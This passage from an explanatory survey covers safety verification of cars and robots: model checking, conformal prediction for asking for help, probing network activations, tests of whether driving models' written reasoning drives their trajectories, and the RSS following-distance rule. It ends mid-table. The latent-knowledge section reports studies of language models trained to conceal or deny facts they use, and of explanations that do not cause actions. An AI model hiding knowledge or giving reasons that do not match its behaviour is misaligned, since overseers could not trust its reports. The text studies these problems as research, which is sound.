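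In the medicine delivery example, the errors are fully correlated. If the robot reread its stored order ten times, it would find the old order every time, whether or not the doctor had changed it. Only a message from the pharmacy would be new evidence.

### Choosing an action without seeing the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system that moves between states. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every next state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state, uses them to update a probability for each state, and chooses its action from those probabilities. Engineers usually assign a penalty to each outcome, so the agent can weigh the risk of acting against the penalty for gathering more information.

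Suppose that a collision at the crossing counts as a loss of 1,000 units, another look as a loss of 1, and waiting for the side road to clear as a loss of 10. After one clear reading, going has an average loss of 5.3. Looking again, then going if the reading is clear and waiting if it isn't, has an average loss of about 1.8, so A looks again. After a second clear reading, the probability of a car is 0.055% and going has an average loss of about 0.55. That is less than the loss from another look, so A goes.

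This plan is best only if the errors in the two readings are independent. If the second reading always repeats the first, the expected loss from going is still 5.3, ten times what A's model predicts. A better model would include correlated errors and an action that gives A a different view, such as rolling forward past the van.

### Calculating how often a system fails

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a requirement holds, taking every path through the model into account. If the engineer has no probability for an event, such as a car that A failed to detect giving way, the checker considers every way the event could turn out and reports the lowest and highest probabilities. If A goes after one clear reading, it pulls out in front of an undetected car on 0.5% of all approaches. The collision probability is therefore between 0, if such cars always give way, and 0.5%,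 if they never do.

Statistical model checking instead simulates many random runs of the model and estimates the probability from the share in which the requirement holds. It can handle models too large or complicated to analyse exhaustively, but its estimate has a margin of error, and the simulated runs can miss rare events.

With either method, the result is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues had to assume how likely a pedestrian was to stop. For a camera network, engineers can measure the error rate, but it changes with distance, light and the object in view.

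### Perception models that err on the safe side

To allow for this, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give the model checker a range of detection probabilities instead of a single number. Their example is a car with automatic braking that approaches a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only when its detector reports the obstacle, and it must stop at least 5 metres away. They build the model in three steps.

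1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 30 to 40 metres.
2. For each bin, they count how often the detector found the obstacle in recorded data and calculate a confidence interval. If it found the obstacle in 90 of 100 readings, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 95%. All the intervals have to be right at once, so with 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.
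3. They widen each interval, because the detector may do better at the near end of a bin than at the far end. To estimate the difference, they fit a smooth curve to all the data.

The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The model checker PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stops in time. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values with the chosen confidence if the widening in step 3 is large enough.

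Their first experiment used a weighted coin in place of the detector, so they knew the true probabilities. The chance of detection fell from about 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres and about 38% at 40 metres. The calculated range contained the true rate of safe stops for every bin width they tried. Without step 3, it did so only for very narrow bins, which have wider confidence intervals because each contains fewer readings.

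The second experiment used YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues built their model from 181,000 readings recorded during 500 approaches at constant speed. They then let the braking system drive 500 times, with the car starting 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second, and it crashed 330 times. Their range contained the true rate of safe stops for every bin width, while the range from an earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never did. The experiment tested whether the calculation would show that this braking system was too unsafe for a real car, and it did.

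The proof leaves two gaps. It assumes that the fitted curve captures how much detection varies within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this was largely true in their experiments, but they have not studied it theoretically. The model also ignores earlier readings, so missing the same car ten times because of its unusual shape does not lower the modelled chance of detecting it next time. An engineer could add lasting causes like this to the model's states, but would have to identify them first.

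### Judging whether a person is ready

A robot that hands something to a person has to estimate what that person is doing and intends to do. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied this with BERT2, a humanoid robot that hands over a part during table assembly. The person says that they are ready, looks at the part and pulls on it gently. The robot checks whether the person's head faces the part, whether someone is pulling on it, and whether the person's hand is on it, and lets go only if all three checks are positive.

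Webster and colleagues estimated the success rate using trials with ten volunteers, a physics simulation that ran the robot's real code, and a probabilistic model in PRISM. When the results disagreed, they looked for the cause and corrected the models.

| Source of the estimate | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First PRISM model, with each sensor right 95% of the time | over 99.999% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
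| Physical trials, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Simulation adjusted to match the trials, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM model with the sensor error rates from the trials | over 99.999% |
| Same model, but with each sensor read only once | 90.0% |
| Same model with grip failures and a software crash added | 88.0% |

The first PRISM model was too optimistic because it let the robot read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 seconds, with an independent chance of success each time. Replacing the guessed error rates with measured ones made almost no difference. Webster and colleagues then noticed that they had measured errors per handover, not per reading. The pressure sensor had failed in 7 of 98 handovers and the location sensor in 3 of 98. If each sensor is read once, the chance that both work is 0.929 × 0.969, or about 90%. As in the crossing calculation, assuming independent readings hid almost every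 failure, this time in a real robot. The pressure sensor failed when people pulled too gently, and reading it again would not have helped unless they pulled harder.

The simulated robot dropped the object in about 20% of runs, compared with 2% in the trials, so the simulation had been too pessimistic. But in one of the 500 later simulated runs, the robot's control program crashed because it could not connect to its motion planner in time, a failure that had not occurred in the trials.

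Webster and colleagues argue that the final agreement between the three methods justifies more confidence than the trials alone. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had used the trial results to adjust the other two methods. The robot succeeded in 88 of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 80% and 94%, so it misses the 95% target the researchers had set for use in manufacturing. The volunteers were also not typical workers, since eight of the ten had experience in robotics and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row.

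One safety requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The volunteers were ready in every trial, so nobody measured how often the robot wrongly judges a person to be ready. PRISM calculated a 100% probability that the requirement would be met, but in its model the person always behaved correctly and the sensors never gave a false positive. In the simulation, the requirement came up in 53 runs and held in all of them, but the test counted a person as ready whenever the sensors indicated it, so it could not detect a sensor error.

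A medicine robot with the same sensors could estimate whether the nurse is ready to take the tray. But the sensors would not show whether she knows the order has changed, because she could look at the tray and pull on it either way.

### A patient who tires

In *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues ask how likely a patient following a robot down a hospital hallway is to collapse from exhaustion while the robot is moving. Fatigue rises while the patient walks, following the formula 1 − e^(−0.005t), where t is the time in seconds, and falls while the patient rests. After 15 minutes of walking without a break, fatigue is at about 99% of its maximum, which they treat as exhaustion. The robot starts and stops at random, and its battery lasts about two and a half hours.

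They simulated this model many times with the statistical model checker in Uppaal, the tool that Kamali and colleagues used for the platoon. The probability of a collapse is negligible for the first five minutes and rises above 90% after two hours. These figures are for a robot that has no information about the patient's fatigue. Lestingi and colleagues recommend that the robot monitor fatigue, for example by noticing when the patient falls behind or by using a wearable heart monitor, and stop to let the patient rest.

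No patients took part, so the figures are only as reliable as the fatigue formula and its settings. The model also can't be used to test the first recommendation, because its patient walks at a constant 65 centimetres per second until collapsing, so there is no slowdown to serve as a warning.

People are difficult to describe with fixed probabilities. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, note that no model of a "typical" human exists and that people change as they get used to a machine. They may become less careful around it, or tire during the day. An engineer who measures how nurses respond to a robot in its first week may get different results a year later, partly because working with the robot has changed the nurses. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore want engineers to state their assumptions about people explicitly, so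 that others can see when a guarantee no longer applies.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A robot can also use its degree of belief to decide when to ask for help. It could ask whenever its confidence is below 90%, but how well this works depends on whether answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten, and for trained networks they often aren't. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by turning a network's confidence scores, however inaccurate, into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The statistical study of the hill-climbing car and the small racing car used conformal prediction to bound perception errors.

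Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which. In their method, KnowNo, a language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then assigns each option a probability, which is the probability of the letter that labels the option, not a confidence level written in its output.

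Suppose that a hospital robot has to succeed in at least 90% of deliveries. The basic method works as follows.

1. The engineers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the correct option.
3. They sort the scores and take the 361st smallest, because 90% of 401, rounded up, is 361. Say that it is 0.8.
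4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

A hospital robot is told to "take this to Mr Smith", but there are two Mr Smiths. If their probabilities of being the intended one are 0.55 and 0.30, both remain possible and the robot asks which is meant. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it goes to the first.

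The correct option is in the set at least 90% of the time. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the correct option is missing, so it succeeds at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. The 90% is an average over all the sets of examples that the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold that ensures the chosen success rate for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its least certain step. Their robots reached the chosen success rates while asking for 10 to 24% less help than with the other methods tested.

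Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to produce smaller sets, then applies conformal prediction as before. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that predicts the outcomes of several possible movements. It separates uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about which movement would achieve it. This gave smaller sets and fewer requests for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with robots in which one network turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks, because a small early error can make a later step fail.

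The guarantee is an average over all situations, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes about KnowNo. If one delivery in ten is difficult, a robot that succeeds in 95% of ordinary deliveries and 45% of difficult ones still has an overall success rate of 90%. The delivery with the changed order could easily be among the failures, because the old order is clear and matches the tray, so the robot is left with one option and has no reason to ask.

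### When the environment changes

Conformal prediction also assumes that the new situations are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that someone who saw them mixed together could not tell from their statistics which came first. This assumption may fail when a robot calibrated on one ward moves to another, where patients have different drugs and nurses phrase their instructions differently. The robot may then succeed less than 90% of the time, even though its threshold and its way of scoring confidence have not changed.

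Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers on control, verification and runtime checks for machines such as cars and robots. They list "no distribution shift", the requirement that operating conditions match the calibration data, as necessary for trusting a conformal guarantee. They found that researchers often leave assumptions about sensors unstated. Only 8.5% of the assumption labels concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8% concerned the mathematical model. Where engineers cannot justify a probability, some use a worst-case bound, such as the highest speed at which a hidden car could arrive.

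At the crossing, this error can be large. Suppose engineers measured the sensor's 90% detection rate in clear weather, but fog reduces it to 50%. After one clear reading, the probability of a hidden car is about 2.6%, but A calculates 0.5%. After ten clear readings, even if the sensor's errors are independent, the probability is about 1 in 16,000, but A calculates 6 in a trillion. A cannot discover the lower detection rate from the clear readings, because fog makes them more common. It would need other evidence of the fog and a model in which fog affects the sensor.

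## Finding what a trained network knows

The methods described so far start from something explicit, such as a variable, a stored belief or a probability for each state of the road. Some newer cars and robots have none of these. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), one trained network turns camera images and words into movements, and none of its internal numbers is labelled "pedestrian ahead". Engineers can place a small network inside a formal model of several agents, as Akintunde and colleagues did, but this checks only what the network does. To find out what information it holds, researchers examine its internal activity or ask it questions.

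### Reading a fact from the activations

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from these activations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed six vision-language models, two of them versions of the same model. These networks answer questions about images and are small enough to run on a car's computer. For the fact "pedestrian ahead", the method has five steps.

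1. In the CARLA simulator, they created images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is on the road, with 500 of each kind at each of six distances from 5 to 50 metres.
2. They gave each image to the model with the question "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" and recorded the activations of every layer.
3. They averaged the activations over all parts of the image, which left one list of numbers per layer.
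4. For each layer and distance, they trained a classifier on 400 images of each kind. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "pedestrian" if the total is above zero.
5. They tested the classifier on images from a simulated town that it had not seen in training.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training the probe produced the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. An image with activations 1.2 and 0.3 scores 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, so the probe outputs "pedestrian". An image with activations −0.4 and 0.5 scores −0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.8, so it outputs "no pedestrian". The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have thousands of activations.

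The probes were almost always right for pedestrians 5 to 20 metres away and less accurate from 30 to 50 metres. Probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres were also right 81.5% to 97.6% of the time on 168 real street images, depending on the model. The probes mostly failed to detect which way a pedestrian was facing, which a car needs to judge whether someone is about to step out.

The probe has to be simple, because a large enough classifier could find a pedestrian in the raw image, which would show only that the image contained one. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, control for this by training the same simple probe on the network's raw input and counting only the improvement over that baseline.

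Facts about the future are harder to read from a network's activations than facts about the present. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that future quantities depend on what the machine does next. For example, whether car A will be clear of car B in two seconds depends on whether A goes, so a probe for this fact needs a candidate action as well as the activations.

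### Testing whether the network uses the information

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it, because the researchers chose the fact and trained the probe to find it. Theodoridis and colleagues found clear cases of unused information. When asked which blinker was on for a truck 5 metres ahead, one model did little better than guessing, while a probe on its last layer was almost always right. They call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, where the information is missing. A perceptual failure may call for a better image-processing component, and a cognitive failure for different training.

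To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In the example with two activations, adding the probe's weights to the activations for the image without a pedestrian gives 1.6 and −0.5. These score 3.2, so the probe now detects a pedestrian. If the rest of the network relies on the same pattern, its output should change as if a pedestrian had appeared.

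Theodoridis and colleagues did the reverse with a picture of a person crossing a country road. When they pushed the activations away from "pedestrian", the model's description no longer mentioned a person but still included the red barn and the cornfields. But the intervention also changed the stop sign in the original description to a yield sign. These models only describe scenes, so the result does not show that a driving model would brake.

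Jeon and colleagues tested planning in a model trained to imitate human drivers, another trained by trial and error in simulation, and a published traffic-prediction model called SMART. They used one set of probes to read where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, to the nearest square of a grid, and another to read where the car itself planned to be. They then altered the activations for one vehicle, for example so that the vehicle appeared to be heading into the car's path. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART. In some of these cases the change to the activations corrected a wrong prediction, and the plan often moved to a more suitable path.

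This is good evidence that the models use their predictions about other vehicles, at least some of the time. However, the researchers read the changed plan with a probe and did not let the car drive it. The predictions also came late in the first two models, where the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second before simulated collisions. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in that second, and an emergency stop takes nearly two seconds.

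### A robot that keeps following the old instruction

Suppose the pharmacy had told the medicine robot about the changed order, and the robot had still delivered the old tray. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same pattern in robot arms. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four models went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the new one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, two of the models went for the old object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

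Language did affect the models' behavior. On one set of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut the success rate of a model called π0.5 from 98.0% to 11.7%. Probes on π0.5 and another of the models also identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This was fairly easy because the probes read the activations for the words of the instruction, which name the object. An engineer who relied on the probe alone would correctly conclude that the robot had registered the new instruction, but might also expect it to obey, which it usually didn't.

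Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Robot training data often pairs each scene with one task, so a network can learn to choose the task from the scene. In a hospital, a robot that had always collected the same tray from the same shelf might keep collecting it after the order changed.

This limits how far probes can be used to reconstruct a list of beliefs like the one a rational agent keeps. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained two probes on each of the 33 layers of the robot model OpenVLA. Each pair covers 224 statements about objects, such as whether one is inside a container, and 12 about the robot's own actions. An engineer could check such a list against requirements like "never hand over a tray unless the order is current". But a network may act without using anything on the list, whereas a rational agent checks its stored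 beliefs when choosing a plan.

### Confidence and calibration

Engineers can also find out what a system has learned by having it report how sure it is. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. To check this, engineers can group past cases by reported confidence and count the successes in each group.

Robots that output movements usually do not state their confidence in words, but researchers can estimate it from the probabilities the network assigns to its movements, or from how much the results vary over several runs. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that the confidence of such robots often does not match their success rate, and tested two corrections that need little computation. One averages the confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction. The other,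 a form of Platt scaling, uses past results to rescale the confidence separately for each part of a movement. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success from the network's internal activations, so it also works for robots whose movements come without probabilities.

Calibration is useful but does not show that a system can tell one situation from another. The car that always recorded "no car" behind parked vans, and was right nineteen times out of twenty, would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 95% confidence every time. Engineers also need to check whether confidence falls when there is danger.

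A robot can also be confident in its movements while reaching for the wrong object. It may assign a high probability to every movement as it reaches for the old object, because it has practised that grasp many times. Its confidence would then reflect how well it can pick the object up, not whether it is the right one.

### Whether written reasoning explains the driving

Some driving models write a short explanation before they output a trajectory, the path the car will follow. For example, a model may write that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. An investigator could read this explanation as a record of what the car knew and why it acted, provided that the stated reason caused the movement.

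*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of self-driving models, describes some systems that produce written reasoning and a trajectory from the same visual information, without making the trajectory depend on the text. One practical reason for this design is that writing out the reasoning first takes too long for real-time driving.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models whose trajectory can depend on their written reasoning. They edited each model's reasoning, kept the camera images the same and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. They either deleted the text or rewrote the decision, for example from moving left to moving right. Because any change of wording can shift the output a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase.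 For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. They also checked whether the unedited trajectory ended on the side, left or right, that the model had stated.

| Model | Shift when the text is deleted | Shift when the decision is rewritten | Shift when the cameras are blanked | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few scenes |
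| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes. AutoVLA also ran on that set and ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes.

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether there was any text than to what the text said. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the content, but its largest shift was only 19.46% of the shift from blanking the cameras. This comparison understates the effect, because blanking the cameras removes all visual information, while rewriting a decision changes one sentence. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by about 2.1 metres on average, which can matter on a road.

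The last column is more worrying. In fewer than half of the scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 ended on the side it had stated, so its stated direction was no better a guide than chance. The measure is rough, since a car that moves slightly right on a road bending left may still finish to the left of where it started. However, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 1 centimetre apart, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on the other set of scenes. Conversely, AutoVLA's text usually described its direction correctly, but rewriting the text had little effect, so the text may describe the direction well without causing it.

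Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove an object the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so the text depended on the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre the text described.

Correct answers to questions about a scene are not strong evidence of good driving either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects affect a car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing, and models' scores barely correlated with the accuracy of their trajectories. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations in a single scene, and its trajectory did not change. That result is weak evidence, because the larger study by Manalu and colleagues found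 that rewriting this model's decision did change its trajectory on average.

Researchers are trying to make a driving model's written reasoning agree with its driving. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses a conventional rule-based planner to produce training examples, and writes the reasoning from the constraints and safety checks that led the planner to its trajectory. The reasoning is therefore accurate for the planner, but a network trained on these examples could still learn to produce the text and the trajectory separately. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a training reward that is positive when a model's reasoning makes it more confident in its own trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks for agreement while the car is driving. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a van to pass, while the trajectory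 is only a list of positions.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may also hold information that it does not report, because training rewarded something other than accurate reports. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains it using their distinction between a direct translator, which reports what the network has represented, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they have.

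Suppose a hospital trains its robot to answer the question "Is this order current?", and a nurse grades the answers using the order on her screen. When the screen is correct, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer. When the pharmacy has told the robot about a change and the screen still shows the old order, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The nurse marks "yes" as correct. More training of this kind does not solve the problem, because the two answer differently only when the screen is wrong, and in those cases the grades favour the human simulator.

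Probes don't rely on a network's answers, but training a probe normally requires correct labels, and the nurse's labels would have the same errors. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that needs no labels. It searches the activations for a pattern that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Other patterns also have this property, including one that tracks whether the nurse would call the statement true. *MechELK* (2026) adds that such methods struggle with multi-step reasoning. Its method locates promising activations, intervenes on them to check that they matter, and then uses them to elicit the answer. It reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a language model's answer was wrong or evasive. That figure does not measure how often the method would credit a model with knowledge it lacks.

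Other researchers test their methods on models with a known secret. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, and probes could still recover the right ones. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue it.

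These results show that language models can hold information they do not report and that researchers can sometimes extract it. They are less informative about cars and robots. Writing the start of a model's reply works only on systems that produce text. The researchers could also check their results because they had planted the secret themselves, whereas on a real hospital ward nobody would have the answer to compare with.

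### Whether this counts as knowledge

A critic can object that there is no agreed test for what a trained network "knows." A probe might find a fact in the network, an intervention might show that the network doesn't use it, and the network's own answer might contradict both. In the robot arms that fetched the old object, a probe finds the new instruction, but the arms don't act on it. The formal definition of K doesn't settle this, because it counts everything the camera image implies as known, whether or not the network has extracted it.

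Safety does not depend on whether "know" is the right word. An engineer needs to find out whether information about the pedestrian changes what the car does, and an intervention can test that directly. A probe can also be useful without any claim about knowledge. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses simple probes to monitor π0.5 while the robot is working. In a car, a monitor could brake whenever a probe detected a pedestrian and the planned trajectory did not account for them.

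The reply is convincing for facts that reach the network in time. It is weaker for the cars in the collision study, where a monitor reading the same signal would have had about a second's warning. It also depends on testing the right situations, because an intervention that changes the plan in one scene may not change it in another. And it does not help with a child hidden behind a parked van, because the child does not appear in the image and so is not represented in the activations. But the image does show that the van is blocking the view, so an engineer could train a probe to detect blocked views and make the car slow down whenever the probe detects one.

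## Making a system safe without establishing what it knows

A car that slows down whenever a van blocks its view does not need to know what is behind the van. Similarly, some safety engineers see no need to examine a machine's beliefs, its probabilities or the inside of its neural networks if it behaves safely in every situation consistent with its information. Others would accept a long driving record with few accidents as evidence of safety.

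The case for this view is strong. The methods described so far require a model of all the agents, a short program, an explicit list of beliefs, reliable probabilities, or a probe for every fact that matters, and engineers seldom have any of these for a modern car. A rule about speed and distance applies to any driving software, including a network that nobody understands, and it still applies after the software changes. Driving examiners already judge people this way, by watching how they drive rather than inspecting their beliefs. The crossing model also supports this view, since dropping the knowledge operator K from the requirement "A goes only if it knows that it is safe" never changed the verdict.

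### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the company Mobileye, proposed the best-known rules of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS turns the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into rules about hitting cars from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others cause.

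For the first rule, they consider the worst thing that the car in front can reasonably do, which is to brake hard without warning. The car behind needs some time to respond, and it may still be accelerating during that time. The minimum distance between them is:

max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

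1. During the response time, the rear car travels 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

If the distance falls below this minimum, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start until the distance is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the one in front. No collision can happen while the distance is safe, and each time it becomes unsafe, the response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again. A car can also check each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, so the calculation does not grow unmanageably in heavy traffic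 as the number of possible worlds does.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the proof for movement along a lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion. It also describes a way to turn the proved model into Python code while keeping the guarantee. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check than a method of driving.

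One of those conditions depends on how hard the front car can brake. The rear car cannot measure this, so B is an assumption about another agent. Suppose the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It then stops in 20 metres, which leaves the rear car 63 metres to stop. In the worst case the rear car needs 68, so it hits the front car at about 23 km/h even though it followed every rule.

A larger B would cover more cars but lengthen the distance. With no limit on B, the rear car must stay as far back as if the car ahead were standing still, which is 68 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to choose the values. Publishing a value would work much like a public announcement, since every manufacturer would know what the others were assuming, but a driver could still brake harder than that value.

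The rear car's own braking also varies. If a slippery road reduced b to 2 m/s² and the front car could still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance would rise to about 101 metres. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to adapt the formula to such conditions. The system lowers the assumed braking when the model's output indicates a slippery surface, and adds distance when the view ahead is poor. The formula then depends on a trained network's output from sensor data.

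### Assuming the worst behind the van

The following distance applies to a car that A can see. For cars whose next move is uncertain, engineers can use set-based prediction. A program calculates every place that another road user could reach in the next few seconds, within stated limits on speed, acceleration and lawful behaviour, and the car stays out of all of them. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Matthias Althoff and his colleagues leave out from the prediction any behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. The resulting guarantee is that the car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds.

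If a side road is hidden, the program also adds an imaginary car just outside A's view, travelling towards the crossing at the speed limit, and A must be able to stop before reaching that car's path. Suppose A first sees past the van when A is 6 metres from the path of traffic on the side road. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², A can stop within 6 metres from a speed of 5.2 m/s (about 19 km/h), because 0.5 × 5.2 + 5.2²/8 is just under 6. A therefore approaches at or below that speed.

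At that point, A has to decide whether to go. It must travel 6 metres to the side road's lane, 3.5 metres across it and its own length of 4.5 metres to clear it, which takes 2.7 seconds at 5.2 m/s. A car at 14 m/s (50 km/h) covers 38 metres in that time. If A can see 38 metres of empty road, no car that keeps to a 50 km/h limit can reach it. If A can see only 20 metres, it has to stop. From a standstill at the edge of the lane, accelerating at 3 m/s², A would need 2.3 seconds to get clear, so it would need to see about 32 metres of empty road. If the van still blocks that view, A can't use this method to show that the crossing is safe. It has to wait for the van to move, get a message from B or choose another route.

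A can go at the right moment without finding out whether a car is on the side road. When it goes, it still knows, in the sense of K, that going is safe, given the worlds the engineer allowed. It only has to work out whether a car could arrive in time, which is easier than working out whether one is coming.

The engineer's list still matters. A car doing 72 km/h covers 54 metres in 2.7 seconds, so it could hit A even if A had seen 38 metres of empty road. A child might also run out from behind the van, 2 metres in front of A. To be able to stop for her, A would have to pass this van, and every other parked van in the city, at about 9 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for every extreme case, so they settle for assumptions that a reasonable person would make. A probabilistic planner can give a small weight to the possibility that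 a child runs out, whereas here the engineer has to include it or leave it out.

### Checking an unverified driver

Engineers can apply these calculations to unverified driving software by checking each proposed action before the car carries it out. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) did this with OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-4o as the driver. Each decision has four steps.

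1. A program describes the surrounding traffic in words, and GPT-4o lists three pairs of actions in order of preference, such as "slow down and stay in lane".
2. The program translates each pair into a formula of temporal logic.
3. It calculates the set of states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and staying out of every place where another vehicle might be. If this set becomes empty at any step, the program rejects the pair.
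4. The car carries out the first pair that passes. If none does, it follows an emergency plan, which usually means braking hard.

This is a filter based on reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system can get into. Lin and colleagues tested it on a simulated motorway, with 30 runs in each of three traffic settings, and compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without such a filter. The first three columns of figures show the share of runs without a collision.

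| Driver | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Time steps spent on emergency actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | none available |
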